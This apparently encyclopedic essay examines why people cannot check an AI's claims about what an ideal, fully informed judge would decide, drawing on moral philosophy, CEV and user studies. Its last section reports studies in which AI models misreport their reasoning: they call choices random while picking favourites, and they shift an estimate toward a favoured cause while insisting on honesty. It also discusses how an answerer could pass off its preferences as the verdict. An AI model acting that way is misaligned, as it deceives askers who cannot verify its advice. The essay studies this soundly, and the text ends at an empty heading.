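# Why askers cannot check what an AI says an ideal judge would decide

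## What it means to answer as an ideal judge would

The ideal-judge standard is a proposed rule under which an artificial intelligence (AI) answers a "should" question correctly if it gives the answer that a fully informed, impartial and reflective judge would give. No such judge exists, so the judgment is hypothetical. The standard comes from a family of theories in moral philosophy that explain right and wrong by the reactions of an imagined observer. Writers on AI adopted the idea in the 2000s, when they began to ask what goal a very capable machine should have.

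Anyone who builds a question-answering AI needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones. In a comment under a post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, a philosophy student tells a programmer that a chess program should make "good" moves, meaning moves that are wise, well informed and not regretted later. The programmer can't use this advice. He or she needs a test that a computer can apply to the final board, namely whether one side has won. Many factual questions have a similar test. For example, a trial shows whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and a grader compares the AI's answer with the result. Normative questions, which ask what someone should do or what is good, have no such test and no agreed answer key.

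Suppose someone once promised their father never to move him to a care home. He now needs constant care, and keeping the promise means giving up the job that supports two children. They describe this to an AI and ask what they should do. *Self-Help Groups within Nursing Homes*, a study of family caregivers in northeastern Italy, describes a similar case. Regina, a working mother of two, had told her mother that she would never let her go to a nursing home. When her mother's illness led to paralysis, Regina placed her in one, and cried for a year. In *Entangled in uncertainty*, a study of people caring for relatives with dementia, several caregivers reported deep relief that a professional had made the decision for them.

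In the care-home case, the *asker* is the person who asks the question and must decide whether to rely on the reply. The *answerer* is the AI that replies, though a human adviser can fill the same role. Research could settle questions such as the price of home help or the likely course of the father's illness, but it would not settle whether the promise outweighs the job.

### The standard as a formula

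Let *q* be a question and *a* an answer to it. Let J\* be a function that assigns to each question the ideal judge's *verdict*, meaning the judgment the ideal judge would give if there were such a judge. The standard is then:

*a* is a correct answer to *q* if and only if *a* = J\*(*q*).

An answer is correct if and only if it agrees with the ideal judge's verdict. An answer that differs from the verdict is incorrect even if it comforts the asker, most people would endorse it, or the answerer gives it sincerely. The answer must match the verdict in content, but the wording can differ. The content need not be a plain yes or no. The verdict on the care-home question might be that both choices are permissible, or that the asker should first find out whether the father would release them from the promise.

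J\* has no definite value until someone specifies the *idealizing conditions*, which are whose values the judge starts from, what it knows, and how long it reflects. Different conditions can yield different verdicts, so an answerer has some freedom in which verdict to give.

J\*(*q*) is also counterfactual, because it stands for what someone would say in circumstances that do not exist. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, compares theories of this type to a familiar account of colour. On that account, a ripe tomato in a closed cupboard is red because it would look red to ordinary people in daylight. In the same way, one answer to the care-home question can be correct though no ideal judge has ever considered it. The comparison fails in one respect, because no one can consult the judge the way anyone can open the cupboard. Philosophers dispute how far people can know the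 verdict without consulting the judge.

### Observers and advisors

Harman traces the idea to three Scottish philosophers of the 18th century, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe reconstructs Smith's account, in which the judge, called the "impartial spectator", grows out of ordinary social life. People learn to see their own conduct through the eyes of those around them. They then notice that real onlookers often lack facts or have a stake in the outcome, so they imagine one who is well informed and has no stake. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a spectator who applies one society's standards fairly from a universal spectator who takes everyone affected into account. Only the universal spectator can condemn the society's standards, such as its acceptance of slavery.

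Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern statement of the ideal observer theory in 1952. He held that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what each outcome would be like for each person, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left moral knowledge off the list because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. The list is still demanding, and Firth accepted that any plausible version of it would be "a partial description of God".

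Firth wanted to explain what moral words mean. Ben-Moshe notes that Richard Brandt used the ideal observer mainly to supply a standard of correctness for moral judgments. J\*(*q*) is closer to Brandt's use, because a developer can grade answers by it without believing that the meaning of "should" involves ideal judges.

A deeper disagreement is about how the observer's reaction relates to rightness. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, describes the theory as holding that acts are right *because* an ideal observer would approve of them, so they aren't already right before the observer's reaction is considered. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, can treat the observer's approval as very good evidence of those facts. The realist can still use the formula, but only as a guide to the best available answer, since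 an ideal judge who merely tracks the moral facts could in principle get them wrong.

Firth's observer looks at the asker from outside. Another approach, which dates back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, is to start from what the asker wants and work out what they would want with better information. A puzzle retold by crazy88 and a co-author shaped this approach. Someone who wants to see a film ought to look up the showtimes, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. So people should not always do what their informed selves would want to do. The solution is to ask what the informed self would *advise* the actual, uninformed self to do.

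Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of their situation and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati later named such views "Ideal Advisor" theories. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith applied the approach to reasons for action, which he tied to what a fully rational version of the agent would want the agent to do. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concluded that the earlier book had given the wrong answer to one of its central questions, whether we can use reasoning to criticise a person's most basic desires, and he looked for a better answer in the metaphysics of agency.

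An observer and an advisor may well give the care-home asker different answers. Firth's observer has no special tie to anyone in the family. An advisor of Railton's type begins with what this asker cares about, so an asker who cares a great deal about keeping their word might hear that the promise comes first. Some proposals for AI advisors combine the two. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe a system that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but takes the user's own principles and values into account. The more recent *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* treats their proposal as the foundational model for such systems.

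### A deliberation that no one runs

The best-known version in writing on AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his *volition*. This case is easy because Fred lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred now needs whole disciplines, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. The care-home question falls somewhere between these cases. The asker already has most of the facts but lacks a way to weigh them, which no one can supply by revealing another fact.

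Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only so far as those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the first two conditions relative to the AI: people would know everything it knows, and would think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. Extrapolation serves a practical purpose here. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, an AI that uses it to find out what people value only has to come close enough, while a philosopher who defines what is good for someone needs a definition that gives a plausible answer in every case. The ideal-judge standard has to meet the philosopher's requirement, because it defines what makes an answer correct and so must give a verdict on whatever an asker may ask.

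Yudkowsky offered the definition "in poetic terms". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make one exact. Indirect normativity, as EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it, means specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly. Christiano's construction has three steps:

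1. Define one person's mind mathematically, as the model that a search would find to explain detailed data about that person's brain.
2. Define an imagined environment in which this mind has a computer of unlimited power. The person can build pleasant surroundings, create a community out of copies of themselves or simulations of others, and take as long as they need.
3. Let whatever the process finally outputs fix what the AI should pursue.

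No real computer could run this deliberation, but the AI only needs to reason about its likely output, as a participant in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* put it. We can tell that seven to the millionth power is odd without calculating it, and an AI might similarly conclude that the imagined person would not end up in favour of torture.

One participant in that discussion objected that a person shut away for a lifetime with a single moral question might grow bored or resentful and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could make their surroundings comfortable and find company, but conceded that their values might shift in other ways. For example, someone who realises that they exist only in a hypothetical scenario may change their mind about how much such people matter. Another participant imagined replacing the brain data in the definition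 with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which only an impossibly long search could recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same goal, but an AI that reasoned from the definition alone could not even work out that torture is bad. A verdict can therefore be well defined even when there is no practical way to work out what it is. Christiano said that the proposal did not solve the problem of controlling AI, but that it was, as far as Christiano knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction.

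Christiano's later essays on the site Arbital bring the idea closer to question answering. *Indirect decision theory* first defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. It then applies the same definition to single actions, because whole worlds are vast and hard to evaluate while actions are "close to home". *Implementing our considered judgment* imagines a function J that returns the "right" answer to any question. A machine could then compute J("What should the machine do?") and act on the answer.

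That essay defines "right" by imagining a real person who spends a few days on a question *Q* and can put any related question to J along the way. The care-home asker might ask J what the father understood by the promise, or what the children would lose. R<sub>J</sub>(*Q*) is the answer the person ends up with. J captures the person's considered judgment when J = R<sub>J</sub>, that is, when further reflection with J's help would change none of its answers. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such function exists, provided that J may answer partly at random, but it does not guarantee a good one. Reflection can improve a person's judgment only if the person already knows roughly how to reflect. The essay gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction.

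### Why people find the standard attractive

The ideal-judge standard avoids the problems of two simpler rules. If a developer counted an answer as correct when most people agree with it, majority opinion could never be wrong. Counting an answer as correct when it matches moral facts that hold independently of every possible judge would require the developer to assume that there are such facts. Kawall describes the appeal of ideal observer theories in the same way. They allow moral beliefs to be correct or incorrect, because the observer is fully informed and consistent, and they need no strange extra facts to make them so.

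Kawall quotes Brandt's 1955 list of seven merits of the theory, and the care-home case illustrates most of them. Any fact that seems relevant on reflection can count, from the father's fear of institutions to the children's ages. The theory explains how two siblings can agree on all of those facts and still disagree about what to do. It also explains why the asker would rather consult a knowledgeable and impartial friend than a cousin who hopes to inherit the house, and why people give up opinions that they trace to self-interest or ignorance. Caregivers do something similar when they come to see an old promise as naive.

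Brandt also thought that the theory gave feelings a proper role in moral thinking. Sympathy for the father belongs in the asker's thinking, but the asker's feelings don't settle the matter. On the rival emotive theory, a moral judgment expresses the speaker's own attitude, which makes it hard to explain how someone could judge that moving their father is right and still hate the thought of it. Ideal observer theory can explain this because the attitude that counts is the observer's. The remaining merits are that the theory accounts for how varied right and wrong acts are, since they need share nothing except the observer's reaction, and that it leaves moral opinions open to objective criticism. The last is probably the most important for AI.

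People who design AI systems have their own reason to appeal to an ideal judge. A programmer who lists the values a machine should serve may leave one out and not notice until the machine has acted. A standard based on what people would want on reflection covers values that nobody thought to list. It also sounds, at least, like something a computer could approximate by taking a model of how a person decides, correcting the factual beliefs in it, and running it for longer.

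Openness to criticism matters most when a whole society is wrong. If someone in a slaveholding society had trained an AI and graded its answers by majority opinion, a defence of slavery would have earned full marks. Under the ideal-judge standard, that answer would have been incorrect even if no one alive had said so, provided the judge gave the interests of enslaved people the same weight as anyone else's.

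## Why the asker cannot check a single answer

An asker in that slaveholding society who received the correct answer would have had no way to tell that it was correct, and might have concluded that the AI was broken. Nobody ever issues the ideal judge's verdict, so an asker can never compare an answer with it. The *verification gap* is this inability to observe the verdict. It would matter little if the asker could check the answer against something else they could observe.

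### What counts as a check

A check on an answer is an observation that is more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong. In symbols, an observation *E* is a check when:

P(*E* | right) > P(*E* | wrong)

The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the check. If they are equal, the asker learns nothing from the observation. If the observation is more probable when the answer is wrong than when it is right, it counts against the answer.

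Suppose an AI says that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and a doctor is 70% confident it is right. The doctor then looks up a large trial of the drug. Suppose trials of this size report no effect for 5% of drugs that work and 90% of drugs that don't. If this one reports no effect, the doctor's confidence should fall from 70% to about 11%, so a single observation nearly settles the question.

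Suppose the AI tells the care-home asker to move their father. It explains that the asker made the promise before anyone knew how much care he would need, and that two children depend on the job. The asker wants an observation that would test this answer as the trial tested the doctor's.

### Where the usual checks fail

The asker cannot look up the ideal judge's verdict, which would be the most direct check. Courts publish their judgments and examiners keep answer sheets, but the ideal judge's verdict is only hypothetical, so no one can witness it or find a record of it, now or later.

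The asker might instead wait to see how things turn out. Six months on, the father may have made friends in the home, or he may have stopped eating. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, and if that includes facts about the future, how the father fares bears on the verdict. But the asker never learns how he would have fared living with them. They also have to decide how much his contentment counts against a broken promise, which is the question they started with. Regina's year of crying doesn't show that an ideal judge would have told her to keep her mother at home, since people can grieve over a choice that was right.

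When people can't check an answer, they usually check its source. A patient who can't read a scan can ask how often the radiologist's past diagnoses were right. That record exists only because someone could mark those diagnoses right or wrong. No one has ever seen an ideal judge's verdict, so no one can mark an AI's answers in this way, however many normative questions it has answered. The AI may have a long record of answers that users liked, but users may like wrong answers too.

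The only remaining check is for the asker to think the answer over and see whether they agree. But people turned to an ideal judge because real ones lack information, have a stake in the outcome and stop thinking too soon. The care-home asker, for example, stands to lose a job. If they could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones on this question, they would hardly need the AI. Still, whether they agree is some evidence of whether the answer is right, and it is possible to work out how much.

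### What disagreement tells the asker

Suppose the asker is 70% confident that the answerer is right, and would disagree with 30% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 questions like this one, the answerer gets 70 right, and the asker disagrees with 21 of those answers. It gets 30 wrong, and the asker disagrees with 12 of those. So the asker disagrees 33 times in all, and the answerer is right in 21 of the 33 cases:

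P(right | disagree) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.33 ≈ 64%

Disagreement lowers the asker's confidence by about six percentage points. Agreement does even less, raising it from 70% to about 73%.

The result depends on the assumption that the asker would reject nearly a third of correct answers. That rate seems reasonable, because anyone who takes the standard seriously should expect an ideal judge to surprise them. A judge who knew more and had no stake in the matter would be of no use to people if it always confirmed what they already thought. A surprising answer counts less against the answerer when the asker expects more surprises.

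When people's views are badly mistaken, their disagreement with an answer can even be evidence that it is correct. If the members of some society would reject 60% of correct answers and only 20% of incorrect ones, disagreeing with an answer should raise their confidence in it from 70% to about 88%. But they wouldn't know that they reject correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

On a yes-or-no question, an asker who ends up 64% confident that the answerer is right should still follow the recommendation, because their own opposing opinion has only a 36% chance of being right. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's general argument for deferring in this way. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do in some area, and I overrule it whenever I feel strongly enough. I keep my own higher error rate in those cases, so I would do better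 to defer every time.

If that is right, the asker's decision rests almost entirely on the 70% they started with. For a doctor or a mechanic, that number would come from a track record, but the asker has no track record here and can't get one by asking more questions. On the figures above, the asker would disagree with an answerer that is right 90% of the time on 31% of questions, and with one that is right half the time on 35%. By ordinary statistical standards, it would take about a thousand questions to tell the two apart by counting disagreements. The asker would also need to know the 30% and 40% figures, and no one can measure how often they reject correct answers without knowing which answers are correct.

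Easy questions are different because the asker can recognize most wrong answers. If the question is whether they may leave their father at a bus station and drive off, the asker might reject 2% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones. If the AI then gives an answer they reject, their confidence in that answer should drop from 70% to about 5%. Raz's argument assumes that the person deferring has no other relevant information, and here the asker has plenty. Lackey objects to total deference for a similar reason. A churchgoer who lets the pastor's word replace all other evidence has to accept it even when the pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisors than as authorities.

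### Proofs, forecasts, experts and slow judgments

Other kinds of answer can also be hard to check when someone gives them, but they differ from verdicts in what a person can check later.

| Kind of answer | What someone can check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows from the ones before | At once, given training or a proof-checking program |
| Forecast | Whether the event happened | On the date in question |
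| Expert's diagnosis or repair | Whether the patient recovers or the car starts | Soon afterwards, and beforehand from past cases |
| Slow judgment by a real person | What the person concluded | When the person finishes |
| Ideal judge's verdict | Only indirect signs | Never directly |

Nguyen writes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that, to an untrained eye like his, a good proof in number theory looks no different from "mechanically generated garbage". But a trained reader or a computer can check the proof line by line, and trained readers will reach the same result whether or not they like the theorem. A moral argument can be valid in the same way, but people can still disagree about its premises, for example about whether a particular change in circumstances cancels a promise. Mathematicians' methods don't settle that disagreement.

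Forecasts are a closer comparison, because a forecast about next year is as impossible to check today as an answer to the care-home question. But anyone can check the forecast next year, and forecasters can get scored sooner by practising on questions about next week or on past events whose outcomes they haven't seen. Ethics lacks even this delayed feedback. People in 2100 will be able to check a prediction about the moral opinions of their time, but that won't show whether those opinions are right.

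Experts in most fields produce something that outsiders can judge. Nguyen calls such fields "obvious", and their experts include mechanics, weather forecasters and aeronautical engineers. Someone who understands nothing about wing design can trust aeronautical engineering because planes rarely crash. In "subtle" fields, only an insider can tell good work from bad. Some of these are connected to an obvious field. Outsiders can't assess particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field that is both subtle and unconnected a "cognitive island", where a person already needs expertise to find the experts. Nguyen considers morality one of the most likely candidates but doesn't try to prove that it is one. An immoral person wouldn't recognise good moral advice, and no field outside morality seems to depend on its results.

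A *slow judgment* is one that a real person reaches after long thought, research or discussion. Suppose the care-home asker spends three weeks visiting homes, talking to their father and thinking it over, and then decides. Because the asker actually makes this decision, they can check whether an AI predicted it correctly. This tests how well the AI predicts this asker, but not whether it is right about an ideal judge's verdict, because three weeks of thought don't make anyone fully informed or impartial.

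### Recognising a moral expert

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi called the difficulty of judging the source the *credentials problem*. As Nguyen explains it, Cholbi grants that there may be moral experts, people who very reliably give correct moral advice, and that one expert can recognise another. But moral advice would still be useless to everyone, because experts don't need it and the people who do can't tell a real expert from a fake. They would need moral discernment to judge either the person's conclusions or their reasons.

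The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a related point about disputes. We find experts most easily when we can independently check who gets things right, and she wrote that morality has no "analogue to an eye exam". Lackey separates this problem from the question of whether experts exist. A very modest doctor might doubt every diagnosis and still be right nearly every time. Similarly, an AI might give the ideal judge's verdict nine times out of ten without anyone being able to know it.

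Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion, because hardly anyone is a complete moral beginner. Most people are partly competent, and can use that competence to judge whom to trust. In one of Nguyen's cases, a friend reaches the same moral conclusions as the narrator but much faster, so it makes sense to follow the friend when time is short. In another, the narrator has a blind spot about race, but has reason to trust a friend on the moral questions the narrator can't judge, because the friend has been clear-sighted on the ones the narrator can. In a third, an academic advisor keeps producing arguments that the narrator hadn't thought of and, on reflection, finds better. Evidently, people can sometimes recognise someone wiser than themselves.

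An asker could treat an AI like the friend in the blind-spot case, asking it questions they feel sure about and trusting it on the care-home question if its answers are good. This is probably the best method available, but it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that whatever produces the good answers to familiar questions also produces the answers to unfamiliar ones. With a friend, we have a lifetime's experience of how people's character traits fit together, but we know much less about how an AI's answers to different questions are related. Second, an AI with preferences of its own could give the expected answer whenever the asker is able to judge it.

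The test's other weakness is that it depends on the judgment of the person who runs it. Someone with roughly sound moral views will pick sound advisors and improve, but a committed racist who uses the same careful procedure will pick other racists, and their agreement will make the racist more confident. Nguyen calls this result a "runaway echo chamber". It can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because the asker relies on the same judgment that the procedure is supposed to correct.

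### Predicting a judge without being one

These arguments may seem too strong, since we know without consulting an ideal judge that it would condemn torturing a child for fun. Kawall makes the fullest case that we can often know such things, beginning with the objections to that view. Linda Zagzebski (2004) doubted that we can work out how an ideal observer would react except to the extent that we come close to its standpoint ourselves. We can perhaps become impartial by trying, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1994), discussing Hume, raised the further worry that we can't anticipate the observer's reactions, because they may depend on subtle, long-term effects that none of us can trace. People who sincerely try to apply the standard will therefore disagree just as they did before, and it will give them no shared basis for coordinating.

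Kawall replies that predicting a judge doesn't require sharing its standpoint. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves. We only need good methods, and we have some for ideal observers. We can gather the relevant facts, look out for our own biases and talk to people who will notice the biases we miss. We can also study people of outstanding character. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and spent her life among the poor. If a well-informed and virtuous person gave so much weight to the suffering of others, an ideal observer very probably would too.

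The same example helps with the worry that an ideal observer might be swayed by facts we would never think of. No admirable person has ever treated facts like the weather on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri as relevant to whether a white lie is wrong. Such facts could matter in principle, but anyone who thinks an ideal observer would consider them relevant should explain why.

Kawall then argues that we can know how the observer would react without being certain. We might be wrong about the reaction, but we might be wrong about almost anything, and most philosophers accept that knowledge doesn't require certainty. We also don't have to know that we know. If we did, that second piece of knowledge would require a third, and so on without end. On the view Kawall adopts, a person knows what the observer would approve of as long as their way of forming the belief is in fact reliable.

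Kawall concedes that in some complex cases we will lack crucial facts and get the answer wrong. Every moral theory has such cases, including utilitarianism, which requires people to produce the best consequences when they often can't predict them. A person who acts carefully on the information available may do the wrong thing without deserving blame. That will comfort the care-home asker, but it won't help them decide whether to believe the AI.

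These replies succeed against someone who says we can know nothing about an ideal judge, but they give the asker less than they need. Our methods for predicting bats are good because zoologists have tried them on bats and thrown out the ones that failed. No one has ever tested a method for predicting ideal judges on an ideal judge. We can do without such a test for the torture of a child, since every plausible method gives the same result. But we would need one for the care-home question, where one reasonable method favours the promise and another favours the children.

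The appeal to reliability has a similar limit. Suppose two AIs give the care-home asker opposite answers, and one of them is highly reliable. On Kawall's account, an asker who happens to believe the reliable one may come to know what they should do. But the asker still has to choose which AI to believe, and being told to believe the reliable one doesn't help them choose. Kawall raises a closely related problem for Sayre-McCord's alternative, a more modest "general point of view" that ordinary people are supposed to be able to reach. Two people who disagree will each think they have reached it, and will then disagree about which of them has.

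The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Kawall in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026. Bentham's Bulldog grants that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but argues that if moral truth consists of facts about our own attitudes, an AI should find it easier to discover, because "what we'd care about in certain counterfactual settings is verifiable".

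We can check some claims about what would happen in a hypothetical setting by creating that setting. To verify that a glass would break if someone dropped it, we can drop one like it. To find out whether the asker would change their mind after a good night's sleep, or after reading the inspection reports on the home, we can arrange for them to sleep or to read the reports. But no one can give a person full information and complete impartiality. Researchers could take real caregivers part of the way by giving them more facts and more time, then watching how their answers changed. If the answers shifted steadily in one direction, that would be evidence about the ideal judge's verdict. It wouldn't show whether the shift would continue, stop or reverse beyond the point that real people can reach.

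Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that stars too far away for us ever to see again still exist. This is a fair point against anyone who equates knowledge with verification, but we believe in those stars because of physics that astronomers have tested on the stars we can see. A similar argument about hard verdicts would need a tested theory of how unlimited reflection affects people's judgments, which no one has.

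### What people go by instead

Askers who can't check single answers might still learn from experience which answerers to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

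When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the perfect record persuaded 95% of them in the last conversation, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 420 students, using a last question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the AI with the good record persuaded 67% and the AI with the bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

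The students' one working check was their own knowledge. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, and arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage. This fits the arithmetic of disagreement, in which an asker's own judgment is a strong check on easy questions and a weak one on hard ones. The students discussed factual puzzles for a few minutes at a time, so the exact percentages may not carry over to moral advice, but the lack of feedback does. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on interpersonal matters may never arrive, and someone who asks an AI about a promise to their father will never get it.

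Reading an AI's reasons may not keep an asker from following its advice blindly. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found little sign that reasons make a difference. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Each person first read advice for or against pushing. When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. When the researchers removed the argument and left only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. The advice came from a 2022 chatbot and concerned a single artificial dilemma, so better arguments from later systems might have more effect.

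People also go by their impression of the advisor. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked to a human or an AI before deciding on a donation. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and they rated advisors who flattered and agreed with them as less manipulative. That impression is a poor check, since a manipulative advisor has good reason to be agreeable. Donations were the same whether people talked to a human, an AI or no one, so a favourable impression doesn't always change what people do.

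The closest study of what attracts people to a moral advisor is by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 adults in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

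- The fully matched advisor recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The advisor that matched only the decision also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen your reputation.
- The advisor that matched only the reasons recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar problem, 40% of their choices went to the one that matched only their reasons, 31% to the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, and 29% to the one that matched only their decision. So people don't simply look for an advisor who tells them to do what they already favour. They may want to hear the other side from someone who shares their values, though Park and colleagues say they can't establish this from their data.

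The preference faded when participants considered giving the same advisors new tasks without seeing what they would say. Choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the advisor that matched only the reasons to the fully matched one. Participants turned down all three advisors in 12% of cases when the task was to consult one, 27% when it was to let one draft a message, and 38% when it was to let one act for them. Those with stronger value priorities were more likely to refuse to consult an advisor or let it draft. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so the participant might have decided differently.

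For each dilemma, Park and colleagues had a language model write four replies, defending each of the two options from each of the two competing values. Other people who read the replies could usually tell which value each one appealed to. So a language model can use the asker's own values to argue either for moving the father or for keeping him at home. Askers seem to like reasons that appeal to their values, but such reasons are about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, so an answerer could use them to steer the asker.

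## How an answerer can present its own preferences as the verdict

An AI can't easily mislead an asker on a question they can judge for themselves. The care-home asker would never believe that an ideal judge would have them abandon their father, but they might believe it would have them move him into a home, keep him at home, or hire a nurse and work part-time. For any question *q*, let S(*q*) be the set of answers that the asker can't rule out with any check they have. An honest answerer gives its best estimate of the verdict J\*(*q*), but one with preferences can pick the answer in S(*q*) it likes best and say that the ideal judge would give it. The asker can't tell which they are dealing with.

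A *preference* here is any tendency to favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the verdict. An AI can have one without feelings, just as a shop's recommendation system can favour the shop's own brand. The preference does no harm when S(*q*) contains only one answer, or when the answerer's favourite matches the verdict. It matters more for askers who know less, because they can rule out fewer answers. For example, a nurse who had worked in care homes would spot advice that relied on false claims about care homes, but someone without that experience might not.

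### Where the freedom comes from

Some answers stay in S(*q*) because the asker lacks facts, and others because nobody has settled the idealizing conditions. An answerer that settles those conditions for itself can often reach the answer it wants.

For example, the answerer can choose whose values the judge starts from, and that choice may change the verdict. A judge that starts from the asker's values, as Railton's advisor does, may put the promise first. If it starts from the values of everyone affected, the two children count as much as the asker, and the job that supports them may outweigh the promise.

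The verdict also depends on what the judge knows. Suppose the father would hate the home for a month and then settle in happily. A judge who knows the future would recommend the move, but one who knows only what the asker could find out today might advise against it, because the father is certainly afraid and might not settle in. An asker could reasonably want advice from whoever knows most, or advice suited to someone who has to take risks.

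Firth's observer imagines every outcome vividly, but a father's frightened first night in a strange room is much easier to picture than three years in which his family slowly runs short of money. A judge that responds most to what it pictures most sharply may keep him at home, while one that corrects for this and adds up the small losses may move him.

Reflection can also stop at different points. After a week, the judge may think that the asker has to keep the promise. After a month, it may decide that promises lapse when circumstances change in ways neither person foresaw. Later still, it may notice that a promise is of little use if it lapses as soon as it becomes hard to keep, and return to its first view.

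Two settings for each of the four conditions give 16 possible judges, and a philosopher could defend any of them. An answerer that wants a particular answer needs only one of the 16 to give it, and can leave out the judges that disagree. *Whose expected value?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposes that our expectations should match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves to think. It concedes that there is probably no single privileged process of reflection that defines this ideal self. It also allows that someone could think about everything the ideal self would consider and still be unsure what it would conclude. An honest answerer could admit similar uncertainty by telling the care-home asker that most of the 16 judges would recommend the move but several would not.

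### Three routes

An answerer's preferences can reach the asker through deliberate misreporting, through unwitting projection, or through training that rewards answers people like.

In deliberate misreporting, the answerer has an estimate of the verdict but gives a different answer, as the cousin who hopes to inherit the house might. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in a trivial setting in *Value Leakage*. They asked AI models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had said they preferred. The models mostly told the user that the choice was random, even when a summary of their reasoning showed them choosing a favourite on purpose.

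In unwitting projection, the answerer tries to work out what the ideal judge would say, fills the gaps with its own views, and sincerely reports the result. Researchers have measured this habit in both people and AI models, and it can be hard to tell from misreporting. Betley and colleagues asked models how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40 million or fewer. The model began at 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly asserting that its estimate was honest. Nobody has counted the spots, so each figure was a defensible guess. Readers can't tell from the text whether the model was misleading them or had no access to what was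 moving its estimate.

Training can bias an answerer without anyone intending it. A developer can't reward an AI for matching the verdict, so it may reward the AI for answers that human raters like. The AI then learns the raters' tastes and presents them as the verdict. If raters like answers that relieve guilt, the AI will tell more people to move their fathers. Betley and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards an AI for answers that score well, will struggle to remove this kind of influence. There is no single correct answer to reward, and one answer alone doesn't show whether the AI is biased.

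Askers get the same answer whether the answerer misreports the verdict or sincerely projects its own preferences onto the judge, so the difference matters more to developers. A perfect lie detector would catch only the misreporting.

### Ability and disposition

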